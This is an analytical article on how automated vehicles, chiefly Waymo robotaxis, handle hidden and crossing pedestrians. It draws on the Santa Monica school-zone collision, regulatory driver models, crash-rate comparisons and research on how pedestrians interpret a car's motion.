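Regulation 2022/1426, under which the EU approves fully automated vehicles, requires "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians but does not specify a speed. It also requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a person who emerges from behind an obstacle. Braking at 8 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, a car needs 0.9 seconds to do this, in which time a child running at 10 km/h covers 2.5 m. A car that passes within 2.5 m of the obstacle may therefore be unable to comply. Another clause excuses collisions when the time to collision is below a threshold as the pedestrian steps out. Because that threshold rises with the car's speed, driving faster makes a collision more likely to be excused, which is a poor incentive.

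Track tests offer little help in choosing a speed, because they measure how a car reacts at a set speed. In 2019 the carmakers' organisation OICA noted that if a car chooses its own speed and slows down as it approaches the hidden mannequin, the mannequin will cross before the car arrives unless the testers adjust its timing. The usual test therefore can't credit a car for slowing down early to prevent a crash.

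### The approach speed in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision shows how much a small difference in approach speed can matter. The Waymo taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone.

Between the start of braking and the impact, the square of the car's speed in mph fell from 17² to about 6², a drop of 253. Under equally hard braking, a car that began with a smaller square than that would have stopped within the same distance. The highest such speed is

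√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

So a car approaching at any speed below about 15.9 mph (25.6 km/h) would have stopped short of the girl. This is an illustration, not a finding about the crash, because it assumes that the published speeds are exact, that the slower car would have braked just as hard from the same point, and that the girl would have appeared and moved as she did. Small changes to the inputs do not change the conclusion much. If the approach speed had been 18 mph instead of 17, for example, the limit would be 17.0 mph, still only about 1 mph below the approach speed.

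Assuming braking at 0.8 g, the car would have stopped about 35 cm short at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and almost 2 m short at 10 mph. A slower car would also have arrived later, and the girl needed only a little more time to get clear because she had already crossed most of the taxi's width.

The published figures don't show whether the taxi exceeded 15 mph before it left the slower zone, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that it probably did. The car travelled roughly 9 m between crossing the boundary and starting to brake. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating at about 0.7 m/s², which is gentle for a car. If it did, it obeyed the limit but was speeding up beside a line of cars outside a school. A record of its speed over the few seconds before it braked would settle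 the question.

The taxi would probably not have met the second RSS condition. If it braked steadily from 17 to 6 mph, it averaged about 11.5 mph (18.5 km/h), and somewhat more if the time before braking counts. A nine-year-old crossing a street would rarely run that fast. The condition has no legal force, but meeting it would probably have required a slower approach, even though RSS is designed to limit a car's responsibility.

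### Fast braking or a slower approach

Waymo presents the reduction in speed as evidence that its system improves safety, and estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that outsiders cannot easily verify this because the company has not released a video. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asks Waymo to release video showing what the child was doing before she emerged. It might reveal whether the girl, her car door or her feet beneath the queued cars were visible earlier.

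Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, makes a more basic objection in the same article. He argues that a careful driver would have avoided the need for an emergency stop by adjusting to the confusion of school drop-off or taking another route. As a comparison, he says that old drivers have slower reflexes than young drivers but much better safety records.

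Waymo's comparison doesn't address that objection because it assumes the human driver also approached at 17 mph. Koopman's careful driver would have needed to go slower than the taxi to do better. If the human braked about a quarter of a second later than the taxi, as Waymo's figures imply, they would have had to approach at roughly 12 to 14 mph to stop in time. That speed is plausible for a driver who expects children to run out, but nobody has published measurements of how fast drivers passed that queue.

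In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymo's cars keep to speed limits, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. Arithmetic supports this, since a car travelling at the legal 25 mph that braked from the same point as the taxi would have hit the girl at about 19 mph. A human driver's normal reaction delay would have made the impact harder still.

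The taxi may therefore have done better than a typical driver but worse than a careful one. The careful driver is the more useful standard for an operator that can choose the speed of every car in its fleet. The school, the hour and the children nearby were unusually strong warning signs. Passing a queue about 35 m long at 10 mph instead of 17 takes roughly three seconds longer, and the taxi had no passenger to delay. The case for slowing this much is strong outside a school at 8:30 am, though it would be hard to justify beside every parked car in a city.

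### The federal investigations

Two agencies are examining the crash, and neither has announced a conclusion as of early December 2026. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the taxi used "appropriate caution" given the school and the young pedestrians nearby. The inquiry therefore covers the taxi's choice of speed, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones and what the taxi did after the impact.

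NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how often each car has driven through one, and how its software recognises children and groups of children. It also asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, and for the paths the software planned for the car and predicted for other road users. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software treats a queue outside a school differently from one elsewhere.

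The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA's notice, written five days after the crash, describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB's later account, based on video from the school and the taxi, describes a queue waiting at a stop sign. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable. Either way, a driver could expect children to get out, but software that treats parked cars as a warning sign might overlook a queue of cars in a traffic lane.

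On 9 November NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles respond to stopped school buses, which also commonly hide children. American traffic law generally requires cars to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, so the car doesn't have to choose a speed for passing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars could slow or stop for a bus and then drive past it. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix across its fleet. In one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly, then started moving again while a student was crossing.

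## Comparing the response with that of a human driver

Whether the taxi in Santa Monica responded well depends on which driver one compares it with. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two possible kinds of benchmark, taken from a draft of ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving. The first limits how often the system may behave dangerously, such as once in a given number of hours. The second uses a model driver, and requires the system to prevent every crash that a "competent and careful human driver" would have prevented. Checking the first requires a great many miles of driving, while the second can be used to judge a single event if someone decides how fast the model driver was going, how soon they reacted and how hard they braked.

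Waymo's model driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), is never drunk or drowsy and never looks away from a developing danger. Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everyone's attention leaves the road at times.

### How surprise leads to braking

Older models use a fixed driver reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds to respond to brake lights. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that real reaction times vary widely with the situation, and that there is often no obvious moment to measure them from. A person walking towards a kerb may be in view for several seconds before anyone could tell that they will not stop. The researchers therefore measure reaction time from the first surprising observation. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) defines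 this kind of surprise as a violation of someone's expectations about the outside world, such as how another road user will behave.

For a pedestrian, the steps would be as follows.

1. The driver expects the person to stop at the kerb.
2. At time T₁ comes the first evidence against this, perhaps a stride that does not shorten near the edge.
3. The evidence builds until time T₂, when it is clear that the person is crossing. The interval from T₁ to T₂ is the ramp-up time.
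4. The car begins to brake or swerve after a response time, counted from T₁, of

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If a child runs out from behind a van, the ramp-up time, over which evidence of the hazard builds, is close to zero, and a human driver's car starts to slow after 0.63 seconds. If the evidence builds over a full second, the car starts to slow after 1.1 seconds. Both figures include the time the driver takes to move a foot to the brake pedal.

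The formula comes from 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, none of which involved a pedestrian. Engström and colleagues took them from a study in which more than 3,000 Americans drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors, and two annotators marked T₁ and T₂ by hand. Ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in response times. The researchers also compared the formula with average response times from four driving simulator experiments. Its prediction was close for the fastest average (0.94 seconds predicted, 1.04 observed) but too short for the slowest (2.36 predicted, 3.16 observed). Underestimating human response times makes the benchmark harder for Waymo to beat. Waymo has since fitted the model to other kinds of conflict, so the values it uses for pedestrians may not match this formula.

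Engström and colleagues also outline a version that needs no annotators. Software trained on traffic data predicts where another road user will be one second later and gives each possible position a probability. If the position that person actually reaches had probability p, the surprise is s = −log p. With natural logarithms, an outcome the software rated 90% likely gives a surprise of 0.1, and one it rated 1% likely gives 4.6. The surprise feeds a running total A, which changes at the rate

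dA/dt = ks + λA + v

Here k sets the weight given to surprise, λ makes old evidence fade, and v is random noise. The simulated driver acts when A reaches 1. A lower threshold would produce faster reactions but more false alarms, as with automatic emergency braking (AEB). The researchers demonstrated this version with a car cutting into the lane, not with a pedestrian.

### How Waymo compares the outcomes

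Once NIEON reacts, its deceleration increases by 30 m/s² every second up to 8.3 m/s², which takes just under 0.3 seconds. The simulator tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose before knowing which will work.

Waymo runs its own software through the same scenario and counts collisions and severe impacts. An impact with a pedestrian counts as severe if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 10% for an adult or 1.5% for a child. The threshold is lower for children because the lower part of the vehicle is more likely to hit them. New software passes if it does at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group of similar scenarios. Scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists form their own group, so good results with cars cannot offset poor ones with pedestrians. Waymo also gives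 NIEON a faster reaction in this group.

These rules are demanding in several respects, but Waymo chooses the scenarios and sets the reaction time. A system can pass even if it hits someone in a scenario where NIEON would have stopped, provided it makes up for this in other scenarios in the group. The test also excludes any later collision with another vehicle that the manoeuvre may cause, such as a car behind that cannot stop in time.

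Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied the comparison to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with Waymo's software. In the 16 cases where the software needed an emergency manoeuvre, it avoided 12 collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84%. The difference of two collisions is small, but the software's injury risk was lower in all 16 cases. NIEON's result also means that constant attention alone would have prevented most of the harm in these crashes.

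Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON is given the Waymo car's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins, so that the comparison covers only the emergency response. The comparison therefore can't show whether the car approached too fast. The 14 mph estimate for Santa Monica has the same limitation.

In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), alongside a paper written with Delft University of Technology. ReD still uses the idea of surprise, but it also simulates how a driver chooses between braking and swerving, and how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. It could therefore estimate how fast a careful person would have passed the queue outside the school, but the announcement reports no results for pedestrians. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can run such tests, which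 would be valuable because the work is not independent. According to the disclosures in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a preprint on the same approach, four of the researchers worked for Waymo and the company paid the university for part of the research.

### The careful driver in UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, contains a simpler model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed reaction times because a real driver's reaction depends on how quickly the danger develops.

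The table shows how far each model driver would travel from the first sign of danger to a standstill, starting at 50 km/h on a dry road.

| Model driver | Time before braking starts | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON formula, danger appears at once | 0.63 s | 22 m |
| NIEON formula, evidence builds over 1 s | 1.10 s | 29 m |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | 1.15 s | 33 m |

An automated driving system (ADS) with a latency of 0.2 seconds would stop in about 15 m. The UN driver model is therefore a much easier standard to meet than NIEON when a child appears suddenly. The comparison is rough because reaction time starts from different evidence in the two models, and the UN model was not designed for pedestrians. Regulation No. 157 applies to roads where pedestrians are prohibited, although a separate clause requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view.

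City streets fall under a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which a UNECE working party approved in draft in January 2026. The draft keeps the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard. It relies on audits, tests, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It does not prescribe one reaction time for every road. This approach suits varied city traffic better than a fixed formula, but it lets the manufacturer and the authority that assesses the safety case decide much of what "careful" means, including how fast a careful driver passes a row of parked cars.

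### Average, attentive or careful

Comparing a driverless fleet with average drivers shows whether replacing today's driving with the fleet reduces injuries. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose they do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of the other drivers, so a fleet that crashed 40% less than average would still crash 14% more than a sober, attentive driver.

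An attentive driver such as NIEON is a better standard for the last second or two, because an automated system should never be distracted. A careful driver is the better standard for the approach before that, as in the Santa Monica case. Requiring the car never to hit anyone would be too strict, because some people step out so close to a car that it could avoid them only if it were already moving at walking pace.

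Researchers can calculate a crash rate only for the average driver. To calculate one for attentive drivers, they would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road, and Waymo points out that nobody has that figure. The distinction matters less if a fleet's crash rate is far below the average. If a fleet has 93% fewer pedestrian crashes than average, attentive drivers would do better only if their rate were below 7% of the average.

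### Waymo's pedestrian crash record

That 93% is Waymo's own result. Through June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in the Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta areas, and had been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same places. The counts include crashes in which the pedestrian or another driver was at fault.

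Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

- **Underreporting.** NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, whereas Waymo must report every injury to the agency. Dividing the police count by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the benchmark by 47%.
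- **Location.** Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where taxis do much of their work. Waymo divides each region into small areas and gives each one the same weight in the benchmark as it has in the taxis' mileage.

Seven crashes is a small count, so chance could have made it higher or lower. If crashes are independent, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for a count of 7 is 2.8 to 14.4. Compared with the benchmark of 93, that is a reduction of 84% to 97%.

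The interval does not account for errors in the benchmark. The 32% is a national figure for all injury crashes and may be wrong for pedestrians in these cities. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 63 and the reduction 89%. The benchmark is also not adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Even at the upper end of the interval, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the difference to disappear.

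According to its notes on the data (Waymo, 2025), Waymo introduced the location adjustment in October 2024. In the same release, it began counting injuries that appear only in the written description of a crash, which raised its own injury total. Waymo publishes the underlying crash list and mileage, so others can recalculate the results.

### Independent checks

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from IIHS, is the main independent test and handles underreporting differently. Teoh and colleagues left the human figures unadjusted and read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and test vehicles to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They classed 22% as certainly or possibly reportable. On this measure, Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024.

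The study is inconclusive for pedestrians. Waymo had one reportable pedestrian crash in about 50 million miles, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.69, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 97% lower than that of human drivers to 69% higher.

Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers can still be used to check Waymo's benchmark. Their rate is 0.084 pedestrian crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the benchmark's 0.34. The correction for underreporting explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues average over whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk. At their rate, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's 7 would then be a reduction of 69%, with an interval from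 37% to 88%. This comparison is unfavourable to Waymo because it ignores both unreported crashes and the taxis' concentration in busy districts. It is therefore much more certain that there is a reduction than that it is exactly 93%.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, identifies another problem with the federal crash data. About half of the driverless vehicles that crashed were empty, so there was nobody inside to injure. Jang calculates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in injury rates between driverless and human-driven car crashes. It hardly affects the pedestrian figures, since the injured person is outside the car.

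The other problem is that the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to extract details from them and checked the results against separate data on which part of each vehicle was hit. Those data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the language model recognised only 7 of these from the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of descriptions, although they read them themselves and settled disagreements by discussion.

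None of these totals isolates unexpected crossings. Pedestrian crashes also happen when a turning driver fails to look at a crosswalk or a drunk driver runs a red light. An autonomous vehicle should avoid most such crashes because it watches in all directions and is never drunk. If a fifth of the 93 benchmark crashes and all 7 of Waymo's involved someone who stepped out unexpectedly, the reduction for unexpected crossings would be 62%, with an interval from 22% to 85%. The real shares are unknown. To find them, researchers would have to sort both sets of crashes by what the pedestrian did and when the pedestrian became visible.

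Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of its fatal crashes with those of human drivers. IIHS president David Harkey describes the safety benefit as shown "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

### Other operators

Waymo's results do not apply to other companies, whose cars have different sensors, software and rules for choosing a speed. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company published enough mileage data.

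From 2021 to 2024, Cruise had two reportable pedestrian crashes in driverless operation and Waymo had one. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported 53 crashes of all kinds in the same period, of which 10 were certainly or possibly reportable. Without knowing how far each company's cars travelled, one cannot tell whether its crash rate was better or worse than that of human drivers.

Jang compares types of crash as shares of the total, which avoids the need for mileage. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit from behind far more often than they hit the car ahead, and this also held when Jang excluded the largest operator. But this comparison does not measure how often these vehicles hit pedestrians. The federal data also cover only the United States, so they cannot show how driverless taxis in China or Europe respond to people who step into the road.

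## Yielding in a way pedestrians can read

Crash rates leave out encounters in which the car stops in time but the pedestrian cannot tell that it will. The pedestrian may freeze in the road, run, or step back into another lane. Pedestrians judge what a vehicle will do from its motion cues (its speed, its braking and where it stops). Every moving car gives these cues, so the designers of an automated driving system (ADS) have to consider how its braking looks to pedestrians as well as whether it brakes hard enough.

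### How people judge whether a car will stop

Pedestrians are more likely to cross the longer a car will take to reach them. But when two cars are the same number of seconds away, people cross more readily in front of the faster one, although it would injure them more severely. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, attribute this to looming, the apparent growth of an approaching object. A car of width w at distance D fills an angle of about w/D in the pedestrian's view. At a speed v and a time to arrival τ, D equals vτ, and the angle grows at the rate

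wv/D² = w/(vτ²)

If a car's speed doubles but its time to arrival stays the same, its image grows half as fast in a pedestrian's view. When a car 1.8 m wide is 4.6 seconds away, its image grows by about 0.7 degrees per second at 25 km/h but only 0.35 at 50 km/h. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) uses this rate to explain why people seem to judge by distance more than by time.

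Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this habit, which earlier researchers called a bias, may be a sensible adaptation to imprecise eyesight, because a simulated pedestrian with noisy vision learned it by trial and error. Either way, a fast car needs to start slowing while it is still far away, because people are most likely to underestimate it at that distance.

Once a car is close, people tend to take a low speed as a sign that it is giving way. They also start to cross sooner if it stops well short of them, perhaps partly because it stops earlier. In the virtual-reality experiment that Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues used, some cars braked steadily from 50 km/h, starting 64 m away. A car that stopped 8 m short of the pedestrian took 8.0 seconds to stop, compared with 8.6 seconds for one that stopped 4 m short.

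Braking also tips the car forward. A firm stop lowers the nose by perhaps 3 cm, which is hard to see from 30 m away, so this pitch can confirm that a nearby car is braking but gives little early warning. Sideways movement is another cue. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* describes a simulator study in which drivers moved towards pedestrians if they were going to yield to them and away if they were not. An ADS that moves over to leave more room beside the kerb might therefore look as if it will drive on.

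People keep revising their judgement after they step off the kerb. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists ten patterns of behaviour from earlier observations, including hesitating at the kerb, accepting shorter gaps after a long wait, turning back partway, and running or stepping backwards when danger appears.

### Early braking, late braking and creeping

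Suppose two cars approach a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and each stops about 5 m short. One brakes gently at 2.4 m/s² from 45 m away. The other keeps its speed until it is 21 m away, then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Distance from the pedestrian | Speed with early, gentle braking | Speed with late, hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 30 m | 40 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | 31 km/h | 48 km/h |
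| 10 m | 18 km/h | 28 km/h |

The car that brakes later stops 1.7 seconds sooner because it covers more of the distance at full speed. But for the first 1.7 seconds, it moves like a car that is not going to stop. It also has less safety margin, and on a wet road that limits deceleration to 5 m/s², it would stop less than 2 m from the pedestrian.

Dey and colleagues tested the gentle profile with a real car and concluded that it could improve safety when combined with a display of the car's intention. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022) summarise this test in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*. They also cite an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues that varied deceleration and pitch, in which people set off significantly earlier when the car braked defensively. In another experiment, by Ackermann and colleagues, people recognised braking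 faster when it was harder. The most readable braking is therefore probably early and firm enough to notice, rather than as soft as possible.

Human drivers often brake more softly than this. *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?* classes average decelerations of 0.2 to 0.6 m/s² as mild and 1.8 to 3.1 m/s² as severe. That makes even the "gentle" 2.4 m/s² severe, though it is less than a third of the maximum braking on a dry road.

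Yielding does not always save the pedestrian time. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), people decided to cross after 8.4 seconds on average when the car yielded, and after 7.5 seconds when it drove on and they could cross behind it. The yielding average includes cars with external signals, which shortened the decision by about a second, so people probably took longer than 8.4 seconds when the yielding car had no signal. If the road behind a car is empty, stopping for someone who is waiting calmly may delay both the car and the pedestrian. The car must still yield where the pedestrian has priority, and it must be able to stop if the person steps out.

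Creeping forward is the most confusing of these behaviours. A car rolling at 5 km/h can stop within half a metre, so it may pose little physical danger, but pedestrians may read its low speed as yielding or its movement as a sign that it is about to go. The best evidence comes from a small field trial at Stanford University, described below, in which people hesitated when a car stopped and then briefly moved again.

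### Gestures and eye contact

Official road safety advice often tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers, and many proposals for external signals are based on the idea that a driverless car has to replace that eye contact. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) studied how often people communicate this way in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Pairs of observers recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens.

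- No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their lights.
- About 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, in the 475 encounters where observers recorded the driver's hands.
- About 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture.
- 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle or its driver.

Whether vehicles slowed for pedestrians depended mainly on who had priority. At a zebra crossing in Munich, 73% of vehicles slowed and 55% stopped. At the other five places, where drivers had priority, about 20% slowed.

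The observers dropped eye contact from their checklist because they could not establish it reliably. Interviewers instead asked 144 of the pedestrians what they had relied on, and 27% reported mutual eye contact with the driver. About half of those interviewed in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. People may not remember accurately what they looked at, so the 27% is a rough figure, but it is still too large to dismiss eye contact, even though speed and distance mattered to more people.

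The study also covered only roads with speed limits around 50 km/h. Lee and colleagues expect gestures to be more common on slower streets, at short distances, and when two people are each waiting for the other to go. Lee and Domeyer report newer work in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters, but that figure includes movement and gaze as well as waving, so gestures could still be rare.

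### Cars that seem to have no driver

To test how people react to a car with no visible driver, researchers can run a Wizard-of-Oz test, in which a hidden human drives a car that participants believe is automated. For *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), the driver wore a costume shaped like a car seat. The car had imitation sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", but no external signal. Cameras recorded 67 people encountering it on the Stanford campus, 49 at a crosswalk by a car park exit and 18 at a traffic circle used mostly by cyclists.

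Of 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car appeared to have no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself. Nearly everyone still crossed normally. Only two people clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on a day when it approached faster, stopped later and briefly restarted after stopping. Others hesitated that day, including one who had begun to cross but stopped to let the car go first when it seemed about to move again. Erratic movement seems to have disturbed people more than the apparent lack of a driver, although the researchers did not test the two separately, and people on a Silicon Valley campus are unusually receptive to self-driving cars.

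*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a similar trial in everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all crossed in front of the car without any explicit signal.

How many people notice that a car is automated depends heavily on how conspicuous it is. In a German trial by Harkin and colleagues, summarised by Lee and Domeyer, only 18.7% of participants identified the vehicle as automated. Pedestrians and cyclists set off sooner in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, but turned their heads towards it more often. They did not report feeling less safe. The trial took place at a junction where traffic lights already determine who goes first.

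Pedestrians who can cross without an explicit signal may still want one. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a British ghost-driver study, found that many pedestrians reported still relying on the vehicle's behaviour to cross, but that people also wanted or expected explicit communication from future automated vehicles. swiss.tech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* reports that during a two-day trial at a Swiss supermarket, older people in particular looked for eye contact with someone in charge.

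### Where motion works and where it fails

There is a strong case for using the car's motion as the main signal, because people already rely on it and it is hard to fake. A display can show that a car is stopping while the car continues at full speed. Slowing down also makes a collision less dangerous, since a car that slows from 50 to 20 km/h loses 84% of its kinetic energy. Early braking also protects people who never look at the car, which no visual message can do. In Lee and colleagues' observations, about one pedestrian in nine did not look towards the vehicle.

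But slowing down does not show pedestrians whether the car is slowing for them. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* studies this problem in an experiment with cars that approach a red light 34 m beyond where a pedestrian wants to cross. A car that brakes for the light may look as if it is yielding, and the pedestrian may step out while it is still moving. At low speeds, a car that is about to park or turn can cause the same confusion.

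A stationary car gives even less information. It may be yielding, waiting for a passenger, blocked by something ahead or about to leave. With a human driver, a pedestrian can check whether the driver is looking at them or at a phone. An empty driverless taxi looks the same from the front in all four cases, so a simple external signal is most useful here.

In an online experiment with 149 people, Lau and colleagues found that participants were less willing to cross in front of a larger automated vehicle than a smaller one. One possible reason is that, by the looming formula, the image of a bus 2.55 m wide grows about 40% faster than that of a car 1.8 m wide at the same speed and distance. This caution is sensible, but a bus must therefore brake earlier or stop farther back to get the same response. The participants watched videos and rated their willingness, so the study does not show how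 much vehicle size would change when they started to cross.

Darkness removes many of the cues. A person facing headlights may see little of the car's body, its wheels or the empty driver's seat, and has to judge speed mostly from two points of light moving apart. Rothenbücher and colleagues ran their trial in daylight, so their finding that people manage without signals may not hold at night. An ADS can partly compensate by slowing earlier after dark.

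### The yielding game

Clear motion doesn't settle who should go first. In 2018 the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that cautious automated vehicles would let pedestrians step out with impunity, which would slow the vehicles down in cities. The argument can be shown as a small game in which either side loses 1 unit from a short delay and each loses 1,000 from a collision. Each cell of the table lists the pedestrian's result first.

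| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

There are two stable outcomes, in which one side goes and the other gives way. If both wait, both lose time. Let q be the probability that the car keeps going. Crossing costs the pedestrian 1,000q on average and waiting costs 1, so it pays to cross when

q < 1/1,000

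A pedestrian who knows that one human driver in 100 fails to stop will wait, but will cross every time if a driverless car fails to stop only once in a million times, so the driverless car will always have to wait.

The car faces a similar trade-off. Driving on saves it 1 unit of delay, but is worthwhile only if fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out anyway. An assertive car cannot rely on deterring people who aren't thinking about what it will do, such as children, people who are drunk and people looking at a phone, or anyone who misjudges its speed.

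Unlike in the table, a car in a real encounter can change what it does as the pedestrian acts. At 30 km/h it can stop in about 6 m on a dry road, so it could hold its speed until it is that close and still stop for someone who steps out. Holding speed deters people from crossing only as long as they believe the car will not stop, and the car cannot stop in time for someone who steps out 5 m ahead. Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, in *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, study such encounters as a non-cooperative game, in which the players do not share a common goal. Their keywords include "cheap talk", the term for messages that senders give up nothing to send. Braking delays the car, which is one reason it is more believable than a message.

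Pedestrians may exploit cautious cars less than the game-theoretic model predicts, because they cannot be sure that a particular car has detected them and would suffer most of the harm if it had not. Harkin and colleagues found that people set off sooner in front of an apparently driverless car, but fewer than one in five recognised the car as automated, so deliberate exploitation can explain little of the difference.

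### Evidence from San Francisco

Robotaxi passengers and pedestrians in San Francisco have complained of both too much caution and too little. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) quotes a reader who said the cars freeze or overreact to minor obstacles. Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a man spent about six minutes attacking a stopped Waymo taxi with three passengers inside. The taxi drove off only after he had moved far enough away. This is the most serious way to exploit a car's caution, but driving at him would have been wrong. A car in that position needs remote staff who can call the police and find a clear way out.

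Waymo has made its cars less passive. Its senior director of product management, Chris Ludwick, says in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The article also describes a pedestrian who was startled when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He was out of its path, but people sometimes turn back partway, and a car that moves off at once leaves them less room to do so.

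The columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk near his home by taking one step off the kerb and waiting. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen driving past. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and may not stop if adjacent cars do not yield. Fowler answered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

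The test shows how a prediction can produce a deadlock. Fowler was waiting for the car to slow before he walked on, but its software was set to slow only after he walked on. The car was already moving, so it went first. Slowing slightly at his first step would have resolved this, because he could then have shown whether he wanted to cross. Fowler's count includes no comparison with human drivers at the same crosswalk, so it does not show that Waymo's cars yield less often than human drivers do.

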